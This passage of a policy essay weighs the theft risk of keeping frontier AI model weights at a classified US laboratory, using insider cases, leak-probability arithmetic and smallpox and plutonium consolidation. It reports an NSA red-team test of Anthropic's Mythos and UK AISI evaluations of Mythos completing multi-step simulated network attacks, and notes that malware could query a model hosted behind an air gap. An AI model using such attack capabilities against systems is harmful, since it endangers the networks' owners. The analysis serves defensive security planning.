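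Both findings matter for weights. A department without a full list of its systems would struggle to follow RAND's advice about centralising copies. Contracts matter because private contractors run most of the national laboratories. Triad National Security, for example, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA. If the government tightens a security rule but a laboratory's contract still refers to the old one, the laboratory may not have to follow the new rule until someone amends the contract.

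These findings don't apply directly to Venado's network, because the yearly reviews cover unclassified systems. Classified systems have stricter rules and their own inspectors, whose results the public doesn't see. But the same contractors run both kinds of network, and often the same managers decide what to fix first. The classified network is probably better protected, but the findings on unclassified systems may be a reason to want it tested against intrusion.

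### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

In 2026 someone used an AI model to try to break into classified US systems. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. If Warner's statement was literally true, it would seriously weaken the case for hardened sites.

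Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems, some of them within hours. That did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time, according to the AP report, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

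An attacker can find a weakness in a network without being able to break in. A scan of any large network turns up outdated programs and careless settings, but many are harmless because the attacker would first need an administrator's password or access to a locked room. To exploit a weakness, an attacker has to write code that works on that particular system and run it there. Even then, the attacker may control only one unimportant machine, several steps away from the valuable files. Warner claimed that nearly every system was broken into, whereas the official said only that the model found weaknesses, not whether it later exploited any of them.

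Shashank Joshi, the journalist whose article in The Economist spread Warner's remark, wrote afterwards that it would be a mistake to take it literally. He had not seen the test, but guessed that the result depended on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Straight Arrow also reported that the test was a *red-team exercise*, in which an organisation simulates an attack on itself, and that NSA staff had used Mythos to probe the agency's classified networks.

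How much the result shows depends on the test conditions, and hardly any of them are public. Nobody has announced how many systems the testers tried or how they chose them. The testers may have given the model a login, a map of the network or the source code of the network's programs. They may have told the staff who watch for intruders to stand down, or not told them about the test. It is also unclear whether the targets included any Energy Department network, so the result may not apply to a weapons laboratory.

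The biggest unknown is how the testers used Mythos on air-gapped networks. A model on Anthropic's servers can't probe a network that has no connection to them. Perhaps the testers copied descriptions of the systems out to the model and carried its suggestions back in. Or they may have run Mythos inside the classified network, in which case the test itself created another copy of the weights. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency lost the newest version of the model that June. This would fit with the agency using Mythos as a remote service, but an agency can also be ordered to stop using a copy it holds, so the report doesn't show how the testers ran the model.

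In either case the testers had permission to be there. They did not have to get past the guards or smuggle in a drive, and they may not have had to get anything out. The exercise therefore tested only the networks' inner defences. If Warner was right, those defences are poor and the networks rely on the air gap and the guards for nearly all their protection. That would fall well short of the layered defences that RAND's upper levels require. If the official's version is accurate, the testers found the usual sorts of faults, but faster than testers normally do.

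### The British experiments

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 an early version of Mythos became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

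Mythos failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial machinery.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI tested a newer version of the same model a month later. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six between versions could easily be luck. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

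AISI notes that the test networks were easy targets. They were small and had no defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also gave it network access at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

An air gap blocks the kind of access that AISI simply gave the model. A commercial host can't block it to the same degree because its servers have to answer requests from strangers. So if AI makes it easy to find and combine flaws, risk should rise first at online sites, and the relative advantage of an isolated site would grow even if its own risk rose somewhat.

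These results were also half a year old by November 2026, which is a long time in this field. Before testing Mythos, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI is cautious about the longest tasks because it had only six that were eight hours or longer. It was also planning ranges with active defenders, which would be better evidence about a classified site than the existing ranges.

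Hosting a strong model on an air-gapped network could weaken the protection the gap provides. Malware behind a gap normally has to follow instructions written in advance, because its operators can't see what it has found or send it new commands. If the malware could query a frontier model on the same network, it could use the model to work out its next step and might need less help from outside. Nobody has reported such an attack, and the thief would still have to get the files out, but a site that holds weights would be wise to treat the model's query service as something an intruder might use.

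### Patching behind an air gap

An isolated network runs much the same software as other networks and needs the same security patches, but they arrive more slowly because someone has to check each one and carry it across. Suppose a cloud company installs an urgent patch in three days and a classified site takes 30. Anyone who does get inside the classified site then has ten times as long to use the flaw. This hardly mattered when people found serious flaws slowly, but the backlog could become a real weakness if AI models find them by the thousand.

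The NSA may have run into this problem in November 2026, when its classified network suffered intermittent outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outages to patching PHP, a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use. He told Congress that the rate of patching was increasing, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Two unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW that most of that week's wider outages, which also hit banks and airlines, appeared to come from efforts to patch flaws quickly with AI. It is unknown whether an AI had found the PHP flaw.

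Clayton said there was no sign that outsiders had caused the NSA's trouble. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* reports that he avoided a direct answer when a congressman pressed him on whether the cause was internal, but warned that older government systems were becoming obsolete faster. Classified networks with old equipment are affected most, since the manufacturers may no longer supply repairs.

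Patching quickly carries a security risk as well as a reliability risk. The SolarWinds hackers got in through an update, and they infected the customers who installed updates promptly. A classified site that takes 30 days to check an update gives others time to notice a problem with it first, although 30 days would have been far too short in the SolarWinds case. If AI-driven attacks force the site to cut the delay to three days, it loses some of that protection.

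### How a laboratory compares with a commercial host

A count of breaches would make the Energy Department look bad, but it would not be a fair comparison with frontier developers. The Department has an inspector general who looks for weaknesses every year and publishes the totals, and no frontier developer has one. A company that publishes nothing about its weaknesses could have as many or more. The inspector general's findings are also faults that an attacker might use, not thefts that have occurred.

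For classified networks, the bias is in the opposite direction. The Pentagon did not officially describe the 2008 infection until about two years later, and it might never have done so. The published record therefore makes the Department's unclassified systems look less secure than a company's, and its classified systems more secure, largely regardless of how secure any of them are.

The incident totals would also need to be adjusted for the number of sites and the years they have been targeted. The Energy Department has dozens of sites, which foreign intelligence services have targeted since the 1940s, while frontier developers have been serious targets for only a few years. The SolarWinds campaign counts as one incident or as thousands, depending on whether one counts attackers or victims.

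A system's design is better evidence than the counts, and it favours the classified site quite clearly. Suppose that the commercial host's 10% yearly chance of theft, the invented figure used earlier, consists of seven percentage points from attacks over the internet, one from intrusions on the premises, and two from staff and suppliers. If isolation cuts the seven points to 0.5 and guards cut the one point to 0.2, the classified site's yearly chance is about 2.7%, even with no reduction in the risk from staff and suppliers. An unclassified laboratory network lacks that isolation, and the inspectors' findings suggest that it might do no better than the host's 10% and could well do worse.

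The record therefore suggests that a copy on a classified network is probably safer from outsiders than one at a commercial host, but a copy on an open-science system probably isn't. The size of the gap is a matter of judgement, and the Mythos test should make people less confident about what happens once an intruder is inside. In the invented example, about three-quarters of the classified site's remaining 2.7% risk comes from staff and suppliers, who are allowed past the fences and air gaps.

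## Does a larger pool of cleared staff mean more leaks?

Each additional person who can copy a model's weights adds some chance of a leak, even if that person has a security clearance. But a laboratory's headcount is a poor measure of that chance, because most of its staff could never access the weights, and good controls would stop many of those who could from copying them.

### Who could take the file

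Most people with accounts on a model can only query it. Those who could copy the weights are mainly system administrators, hardware technicians who can swap a drive, and transfer staff, who bring each new model into the closed network and may carry the whole file for a few hours. Some researchers who need white-box access could also copy the weights if the laboratory gives them the file instead of a restricted interface. Encryption narrows the group to people who can also get the key.

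Suppose a laboratory gives 2,000 people accounts on a model, and 20 of them are administrators who could also copy it. Adding 20 more administrators would roughly double the insider risk, while adding 2,000 ordinary users would hardly change it. We can therefore infer very little about the risk of theft from an announcement that thousands of cleared scientists will use a model.

### The insider arithmetic

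If each of *N* people has the same yearly chance *q* of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

This calculation uses the formula for independent sites, with people in place of sites and *q* as each person's annual chance of causing a leak. Nobody has measured *q*, so the inputs here are illustrative. With 1,000 people and a *q* of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.5% a year. Adding 50 people raises it to about 10.0%, an increase of 0.45 percentage points.

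A laboratory that limited copying to 20 people, the most RAND would allow at SL3, would add only about 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the developer really had 1,000 people who could copy the weights, it could reduce the risk far more by cutting its own list to 50, which would lower its total from 9.5% to 0.5%.

Some cleared staff are more likely to leak the weights than others. When each person's chance is small, the chance of at least one leak is close to the sum of the individual chances. An administrator with gambling debts and a 1% chance of selling the weights therefore adds about as much risk as 100 colleagues with a 0.01% chance each. Vetting that reliably caught high-risk staff could matter more than the size of the pool.

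*q* is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If one person in 2,000 tries each year and controls stop 80% of attempts, *q* is the one in 10,000 used above. If better controls stopped 98% of attempts, the total for 1,000 people would fall from 9.5% to 1.0%, the same reduction as removing 900 of them. A lapse in those controls raises *q* for everyone at once, cleared or not.

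### What cleared staff have taken

In each of these five cases, someone with authorised access to US secrets took them out of official control or put them somewhere unauthorised.

| Person | What they took | How long before anyone noticed | What failed | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Ho Lee, Los Alamos physicist | Nuclear weapons design programs and data, copied to tape from 1993 | About five years | Users could move files from the classified part of the computer system to the open part | Pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts; prosecutors dropped the rest |
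| A contractor's archivist at Los Alamos, 2006 | More than 1,000 pages, on paper and portable drives | Until police found them at her home on an unrelated call | Working ports on classified computers | Pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour; probation |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | A large archive of documents; the number is disputed | Up to about a year | Weak supervision of administrators | Charged in 2013, never tried |
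| Joshua Schulte, CIA software developer | Hacking tools ("Vault 7") and much else | About a year | Shared passwords, no monitoring, no effective control of drives | Convicted in 2022; 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Intelligence reports, which he posted to an online chat group | More than a year | Supervisors saw him reading material he didn't need and did not stop him | Pleaded guilty; 15 years |

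The cases differ in seriousness. Prosecutors never showed that Lee gave his tapes to anyone, and he said he had destroyed them. The judge apologised to him for the nine months he spent in jail before his plea, mostly in solitary confinement. The archivist had apparently taken work home. But a copy of model weights has left the protected site even if the person who took it home meant no harm.

They held the same kinds of jobs as the people who could take a model. Lee was a researcher, and the archivist handled and scanned documents. Snowden had worked as an administrator, Schulte had held administrator privileges, and Teixeira maintained his base's computer network. None had to break in from outside, so an air gap would not have kept them out.

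Vault 7 is the most useful of the five cases for judging the risk of someone copying model weights, because the CIA investigated its own failure and Senator Ron Wyden later published a redacted version of the report. The stolen tools were on a development network separate from the agency's main one. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) says that an employee took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. Investigators couldn't narrow the range because nobody had installed software to record what users did. Several frontier models would fit in 34 terabytes.

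The network had official accreditation and met every agency requirement. According to the CIA task force, the agency had been slow to extend monitoring to systems that weren't connected to its main network, partly because of cultural resistance. The separate network therefore had less protection against its own users than the main one. A laboratory's isolation doesn't establish that it is safe, because isolation keeps outsiders away but managers may conclude from it that they needn't watch the people inside.

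The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it. The investigators admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known.

The finished versions of the tools were in a folder called Gold, which was several terabytes in size and better protected than the rest. The investigators concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because its size made it harder to export. Frontier weights are about as big, so their size may slow down an insider as well as a hacker, though an insider who could leave the building a few times without being searched could still steal them.

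### When two people have to act together

After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress that the agency would require two people for sensitive administrative work. The US military has long had a similar rule for handling nuclear weapons. A two-person rule for weights would mean that nobody could copy the file, open the rack or carry the drive alone.

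In the best case, a theft then needs two willing people at the same site in the same year. To find the chance of that, subtract from 1 the chance that nobody is willing and the chance that exactly one person is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ − Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹

The table keeps *q* at one in 10,000 and assumes that any two willing people find each other.

| People who could copy the weights | One person is enough | Two must act together |
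|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at the developer | 9.5% | 0.47% |
| 1,050 at the developer | 10.0% | 0.51% |
| 1,000 at the developer and 50 at a laboratory | 10.0% | 0.47% |
| 20 at one site | 0.2% | 0.0002% |

For 1,000 people, the rule cuts the risk by a factor of about 20. Under the rule, adding people at a separate laboratory also raises the risk less than adding them at the developer. Fifty more people at the developer add about 0.05 points, because each could conspire with any of the original 1,000. Fifty people at a separate laboratory add only about 0.001 points, because they can conspire only with one another.

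The assumption that both people have to be dishonest is weak, because a thief can also deceive a tired colleague or use the colleague's password. If each would-be thief has a 5% chance of fooling the second person, deception alone adds about 0.5 percentage points for 1,000 people, roughly doubling the total. The laboratory's 50 people would then add about 0.026 points instead of 0.001.

Shared passwords defeat a two-person rule in software, because one person can log in as both people. Users of the CIA's development network shared administrator passwords, so such a rule would have been worthless there. A software rule also doesn't stop a technician who is alone with an unlocked rack.

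The NSA also struggled to tighten access, even though the most famous leak in its history had given it a strong reason to do so. Alexander announced in August 2013 that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90%. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and had not consistently locked its server racks. A laboratory's promise of two-person control is therefore worth little until someone tests it, ideally by asking a trusted employee to try to copy the weights file alone.

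### Insider cases at AI companies

Among the public cases at AI companies, only the model leak by an employee of Mistral's customer involved weights. The others still indicate how quickly companies notice an insider. Only one of the three below has ended in a conviction.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he took more than 500 files, while a later indictment alleged more than 1,000.

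According to the original indictment, Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google didn't find the uploads until around the end of 2023, about 19 months after the first one. By then he had founded a company in China. Prosecutors said that while he was there promoting it, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

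A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He let the trade-secret counts stand and on 1 September sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

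The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding on the espionage charges, but it makes Google look worse, because it didn't notice a disorganised thief for a year and a half. In Google's defence, documents are much easier to hide in ordinary traffic than terabytes of weights.

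The second case is unresolved. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of secretly recording conversations. On 30 September, OpenAI staff had found a recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, 2026).

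OpenAI estimated that the device had been there for about two days when it was found. But prosecutors later said his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, made throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If so, the company failed to detect the recording for weeks.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later they told the court they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge still released him on bond, saying there was "no spy story", according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. His trial is due to begin in January 2027.

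In the third case, OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and then pitched it to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). This is only an accusation so far, and the files concern hardware rather than model weights.

### Can extra guards make a site less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. Any new guard might be an insider working for the enemy. Guards may shirk, each assuming that another will deal with a problem. And managers who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

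To illustrate the insider problem, suppose a site faces a 10% yearly chance of an attack, and each guard independently has a 50% chance of stopping it. Suppose each guard also has a 0.1% yearly chance of being a traitor who lets thieves in. The total risk is about 5.1% with one guard and falls to a minimum of about 0.76% with six. With 20 guards it is about 2.0%, nearly all of it from the guards themselves. These inputs are invented, but there is always some number of guards beyond which adding another raises the total risk.

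In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the insider one.

Adding a custodian is harder to justify than adding a guard, because a guard might stop an attacker, while another copy of the weights protects nothing unless government help for the developer comes with it. A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk applied Sagan's argument to a case closer to that of an extra custodian, the possibility that Pakistan might set up a second nuclear arsenal outside its normal depots.

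Custodians are safer than guards in one respect. A corrupt guard may open the door to everything the other guards protect, but a corrupt laboratory technician can reach only that laboratory's copy, as long as the laboratory's systems don't connect to the developer's.

The argument about shirking applies less well to custodians. A guard can doze because a colleague is awake, but the laboratory can't rely on OpenAI to watch the laboratory's own storage. Custodians might still shirk because a leaked file may be impossible to trace. If two organisations hold identical copies, each can blame the other, and neither expects to bear the full consequences of carelessness. A watermark like Mistral's, different in each copy, would reduce this temptation as long as a thief couldn't remove it.

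Overcompensation seems the most serious of the three for a classified site. A developer that would never send its weights to a university may send them to a weapons laboratory because of its physical security, and then agree to more users, more frequent deliveries or weaker encryption for the same reason. The CIA's accredited network, with its shared passwords, roughly fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that confidence in the network's isolation caused the neglect. The investigators blamed a rush to build cyber weapons and a culture that put creativity and collaboration ahead of security.

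### Are laboratory employees safer than company employees?

Supporters of keeping a copy at a laboratory can reply that the laboratory's staff are much less likely to leak than a company's. The government checks their finances, foreign contacts and criminal records before granting a clearance, and keeps checking afterwards. Some jobs also require a polygraph test, which federal law bars most private employers from using. Ding's case partly supports this reply. Cleared employees have to report foreign business ties, and prosecutors said that Ding concealed his from Google for more than a year.

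Clearances also normally require US citizenship. Ding and Alfozan are permanent residents, not citizens, so neither would ordinarily have qualified. But the citizenship rule excludes many more honest people than thieves, and AI companies recruit much of their research talent abroad. All five people in the government cases were citizens with clearances.

The available rates are too crude to answer this question. In a 2017 study for the Defense Department, Katherine Herbig counted a little over 200 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Roughly four million people have held a clearance in recent years, so even if we include the spies who had none, the rate is less than one per million per year. At that rate, a *q* of one in 10,000 would look far too high. But Herbig counted only spies whom the authorities had identified, and most people with clearances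 never have access to anything as valuable as a frontier model.

Rates at individual employers vary widely. Google had roughly 800,000 employee-years between 2019 and 2023, and Ding is its only employee publicly convicted of an AI theft from that period, which gives a rate close to Herbig's. Los Alamos has had at least two convictions for mishandling secrets in roughly 300,000 employee-years since 1993, so its rate is higher. OpenAI has only several thousand employees, so its rate for 2026 would be higher than either if the jury convicts Alfozan. These rates don't show that Google's staff are the most trustworthy, because each depends on one or two cases, on what counts as an offence and on how hard the employer looks for offences.

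None of these rates is for people who could copy weights. Even RAND's interviews help little, since only two of its 32 experts specialised in insider threats.

Criminal penalties differ more clearly. Teixeira got 15 years, whereas the standard range for Ding's offence was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. A laboratory employee who took weights from a classified machine would probably face heavier charges than a company engineer who took the same file from a commercial server, although no court has tried such a case. The threat of a longer sentence should deter people who weigh the risks, but it works less well on people who expect not to be caught, or on someone like Snowden who is willing to give up his career and leave the country.

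Monitoring is the part of the reply that a company could most easily copy. A developer could log every access to its weights, require two people for each copy and search bags at the door. The government could help, since the June 2026 directive NSPM-11 also told the FBI and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

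Suppose that vetting and monitoring make a laboratory employee ten times less likely to leak than a company employee, so that the laboratory employee's *q* is one in 100,000. If the laboratory's copy replaces one at a commercial host with the same number of authorised staff, the insider risk from that copy falls by 90%. If the laboratory's copy is an additional one, everyone at the developer and the host keeps their access, and 20 laboratory staff raise the total risk by about 0.02 percentage points. That increase is very small, provided that only 20 laboratory staff have access and someone monitors what they copy.

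## What did cutting the number of holders achieve for smallpox and nuclear material?

Officials decided that too many places held smallpox virus and sensitive nuclear material, and spent years reducing the number. The World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded dozens of laboratories to give up the virus, until only two officially had it. The US Energy Department moved its most sensitive plutonium and uranium out of some of its sites, including Sandia and Livermore. Those two laboratories now share the o3 model on Venado with a third.

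### From 75 smallpox laboratories to two

In 1975 WHO staff wrote to governments and the directors of 823 virus laboratories to ask who held variola, the virus that causes smallpox. They also searched the medical literature for anyone who had published on it. According to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in the WHO's history of the eradication campaign, they found 75 laboratories that held the virus. Many kept it frozen to compare with suspicious samples from doctors. Precautions had once been very light. In 1954 two researchers put a patient's scabs in an envelope in a laboratory cupboard and tested one a year to see whether the virus was still alive.

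A WHO workshop in 1977 concluded that "risk is directly related to the number of laboratories" with stocks, as quoted by the campaign group Third World Network. By July of that year, 57 laboratories had agreed to destroy their virus or hand it over. They gave up little by agreeing, because smallpox had nearly disappeared and many directors had simply not thought to throw their samples away.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that held the virus, and she died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and survived. The laboratory was almost certainly the source, but nobody has established how the virus reached Parker, and magistrates dismissed a prosecution of the university. The official inquiry's *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*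 (Shooter, 1980) notes a similar case in London in 1973, when two people died after an infection that began in a laboratory.

Most of the reduction in the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus came before the Birmingham outbreak, which changed the minds of directors who had been holding out. Eight European laboratories still had the virus at the end of 1978, and five of them gave it up within a year. Arita and Breman (1979), in *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, called the stocks in at least 12 laboratories a real danger to eradication and gave the target as no more than four laboratories by 1980. The worldwide total fell from 13 at the end of 1978 to seven a year later, and to two by the end of 1983.

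Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. The WHO reduced the number of laboratories and improved the remaining ones at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two effects. A rough calculation can estimate the effect of the reduction alone. Suppose 75 laboratories held the virus from 1973 to 1976 and the number then fell as the WHO recorded. That gives about 350 laboratory-years up to the end of 1978, with two known escapes, or one per 175 laboratory-years. At that rate, 75 laboratories would have had about 18 escapes between 1984 and 2025, while two laboratories would have had about 0.5, with a 62% chance of none.

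The smaller number of holders could therefore explain the clean record even if safety did not improve. The calculation probably understates the old rate of escapes, because both known cases happened in Britain, where any case of smallpox would have drawn attention. In a country where the disease was still common, a laboratory infection might have looked like any other case.

The improvements were still large. In 1969 the WHO recommended little more than a separate room with a vestibule. The final two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, got new buildings in which staff showered on the way out and filters cleaned the exhaust air. Each building took more than three years to build and test. Building 75 of them would have been impractical, so cutting the number of laboratories made high-quality containment affordable. Hardened computing sites are also expensive, so limiting their number makes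 high quality affordable there too.

The WHO reduced the number of smallpox holders from 75 to two, while the argument about frontier weights is mostly about adding one holder to a few. The smallpox record is good evidence against spreading copies among dozens of organisations that hardly need them, but it doesn't show whether a third well-run laboratory would have been dangerous.

### Checking that the virus was gone

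The WHO sent teams of virologists, epidemiologists and safety experts to inspect the last few laboratories holding smallpox virus. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the same history, reports that the teams found even highly trained staff sometimes had trouble running these laboratories. The Netherlands sent its virus to Atlanta in 1981, and Britain followed in 1982. South Africa destroyed its stock in December 1983 in front of a member of the WHO's smallpox committee.

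The WHO had to rely on what directors and governments told it about most of the earlier laboratories. Several virologists who had declared in good faith that they had no virus later found some. In 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania.

On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing out a cold room at a US government site in Bethesda, Maryland, opened some cardboard boxes that weren't his. They contained 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox. *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* (Relias Media) reported that tests confirmed variola DNA. The labels dated from between 1946 and 1964, so this virus had existed outside the two official stocks for the whole period in which those were supposed to be the only ones.

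The FDA's own review, FDA (2016), found that nobody was responsible for everything in the shared room. The agency had not made a full inventory when smallpox was eradicated in 1980, nor in 2003, when a federal programme for controlling dangerous pathogens took effect. After the discovery, one official carried the boxes to another building by hand, which broke the guidelines for moving such material. WHO observers watched the six vials being destroyed in February 2015.

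A witness to the destruction of particular vials can't confirm that no others exist. RAND describes the same problem with neglected copies of weights. Better record-keeping would have found the boxes decades earlier, so this is a problem of site quality, but it is also a reason to start with fewer sites. The Energy Department had not finished a list of its own information systems, so it might find it hard to certify that it had deleted every copy of a model.

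### The Energy Department clears its own laboratories

When the United States stopped producing nuclear weapons in 1989, it had plutonium at sites across the country. By 2005 the Energy Department was storing about 50 metric tons that the weapons programme no longer needed. It planned to consolidate this material to improve security and cut storage costs, according to *Securing U.S. Nuclear Materials* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The consolidation had stalled because the department had not completed the disposal plan that the law required before it could ship more plutonium to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. GAO also found that Savannah River couldn't take all the plutonium from the Hanford site in Washington State, because some was in the wrong form.

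In October 2006 Congress went further and told the department to plan for consolidating its material as far as practicable, with the "ultimate goal" of removing all Category I and II quantities from the national security laboratories by March 2012. Category I and II quantities are the amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that need the strongest protection. In January 2008 the NNSA agreed with the reasoning and complained of "too much nuclear weapons material stored at too many different sites" (NNSA, 2008). It planned to consolidate the material at five sites by 2012, which it said would improve security and reduce costs.

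So the department did not consider a site safe enough just because it was a national laboratory. Sandia had given up its Category I and II material by February 2008 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia*, 2008). Livermore followed at the end of September 2012, two years ahead of the original schedule. Los Alamos had earlier been given a target of 2022, but it also received the first shipment from Livermore (NNSA, 2006) and still works with plutonium.

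The watchdog group POGO argued in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008) that the houses around the Livermore laboratory made its nuclear material impossible to protect properly, and that the NNSA had given the laboratory a waiver from current security requirements. About seven million people lived within 50 miles. The trade publication Defense Daily reported that attackers could have used the neighbourhood as cover to get close to the fence, whereas most other weapons sites were isolated. This is an argument for removing the material from Livermore in particular. It would have been just as strong if Livermore had been the only site, and it gives no reason to close a well-placed site.

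The security of the receiving sites mattered as much as the number of sites holding material. Some of Livermore's material went to Y-12 in Tennessee, where three peace activists reached the outer wall of the uranium store two months before Livermore finished shipping its material out.

The work was slow, taking five years. *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Riley, 2013) describes about 1,700 items, nearly all of which staff had to process and stabilise before shipping. Livermore kept its plutonium research, because its staff trained to do the high-security part at Los Alamos, Nevada and Idaho. The sharing of o3 works in much the same way.

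The department estimated in 2008 that the change would save about $30 million a year in security costs. By the time the work was done, the forecast had risen to about $40 million a year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014). To keep guards who knew their jobs were ending, Livermore offered each of them $50,000 to stay until the last shipment. It expected to pay about $15.2 million in total, enough for roughly 300 people.

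In early 2012 someone complained to the Department of Energy's inspector general that Livermore was trying to keep its nuclear material and was overspending on security. The inspector general's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012) did not substantiate the allegations and found the removal on schedule. But the inspectors relied on a site office official's statement that staff had validated the quantities against the progress reports, and did not check the quantities themselves.

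None of this measures whether theft became less likely. The clearest demonstrated benefit is financial, since every site with Category I material needs its own expensive guard force. A department that consolidates to save money may not spend more on the remaining sites.

### How well the comparison fits weights

When the department moved plutonium from Livermore to Savannah River, Livermore no longer had it. Model weights differ in an important way, because the original site keeps its copy until someone deletes it. The nuclear case therefore supports replacing a weak site with a stronger one, but gives little support for adding a copy.

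Splitting a stock of metal also divides what a thief can take. Suppose the department spreads its plutonium evenly over *n* sites, each with a small yearly chance *p* of losing everything it holds. The expected loss, as a share of the stock, is

n × p × (1/n) = p

This is the same for one site as for ten. With weights, each site holds the whole model, so the chance of losing it is roughly *n* × *p* and grows with every site. The argument for fewer sites is therefore stronger for weights than for a divisible material. (Real plutonium is somewhere in between, because a bomb needs only some kilograms and Livermore had about a ton of plutonium and uranium.)

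Model weights are more like smallpox than plutonium, because both can be copied while the original stays in place. A virologist could take a drop from a vial, grow more and put the vial back, and a count of the vials would not reveal it. Checking a server for missing files would likewise not reveal that someone had copied them. With plutonium, an inspector can at least weigh the material and compare the result with the records. An inventory of weights helps to find forgotten copies, but even a perfect inventory is no evidence that nobody has stolen one.

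Model weights are easier to destroy than smallpox samples. Staff can erase a model in minutes, and if they have kept it encrypted, destroying every copy of the key also makes any forgotten backups useless. The WHO had no comparable way to deal with a forgotten box of samples in a cold room. Deletion works only if nobody has saved the key or an unencrypted copy, and a research team facing a deadline to give up its model might be tempted to save one. The approaching closure of the Birmingham smallpox laboratory reportedly led its head to increase his work with the virus so that he could finish in time.

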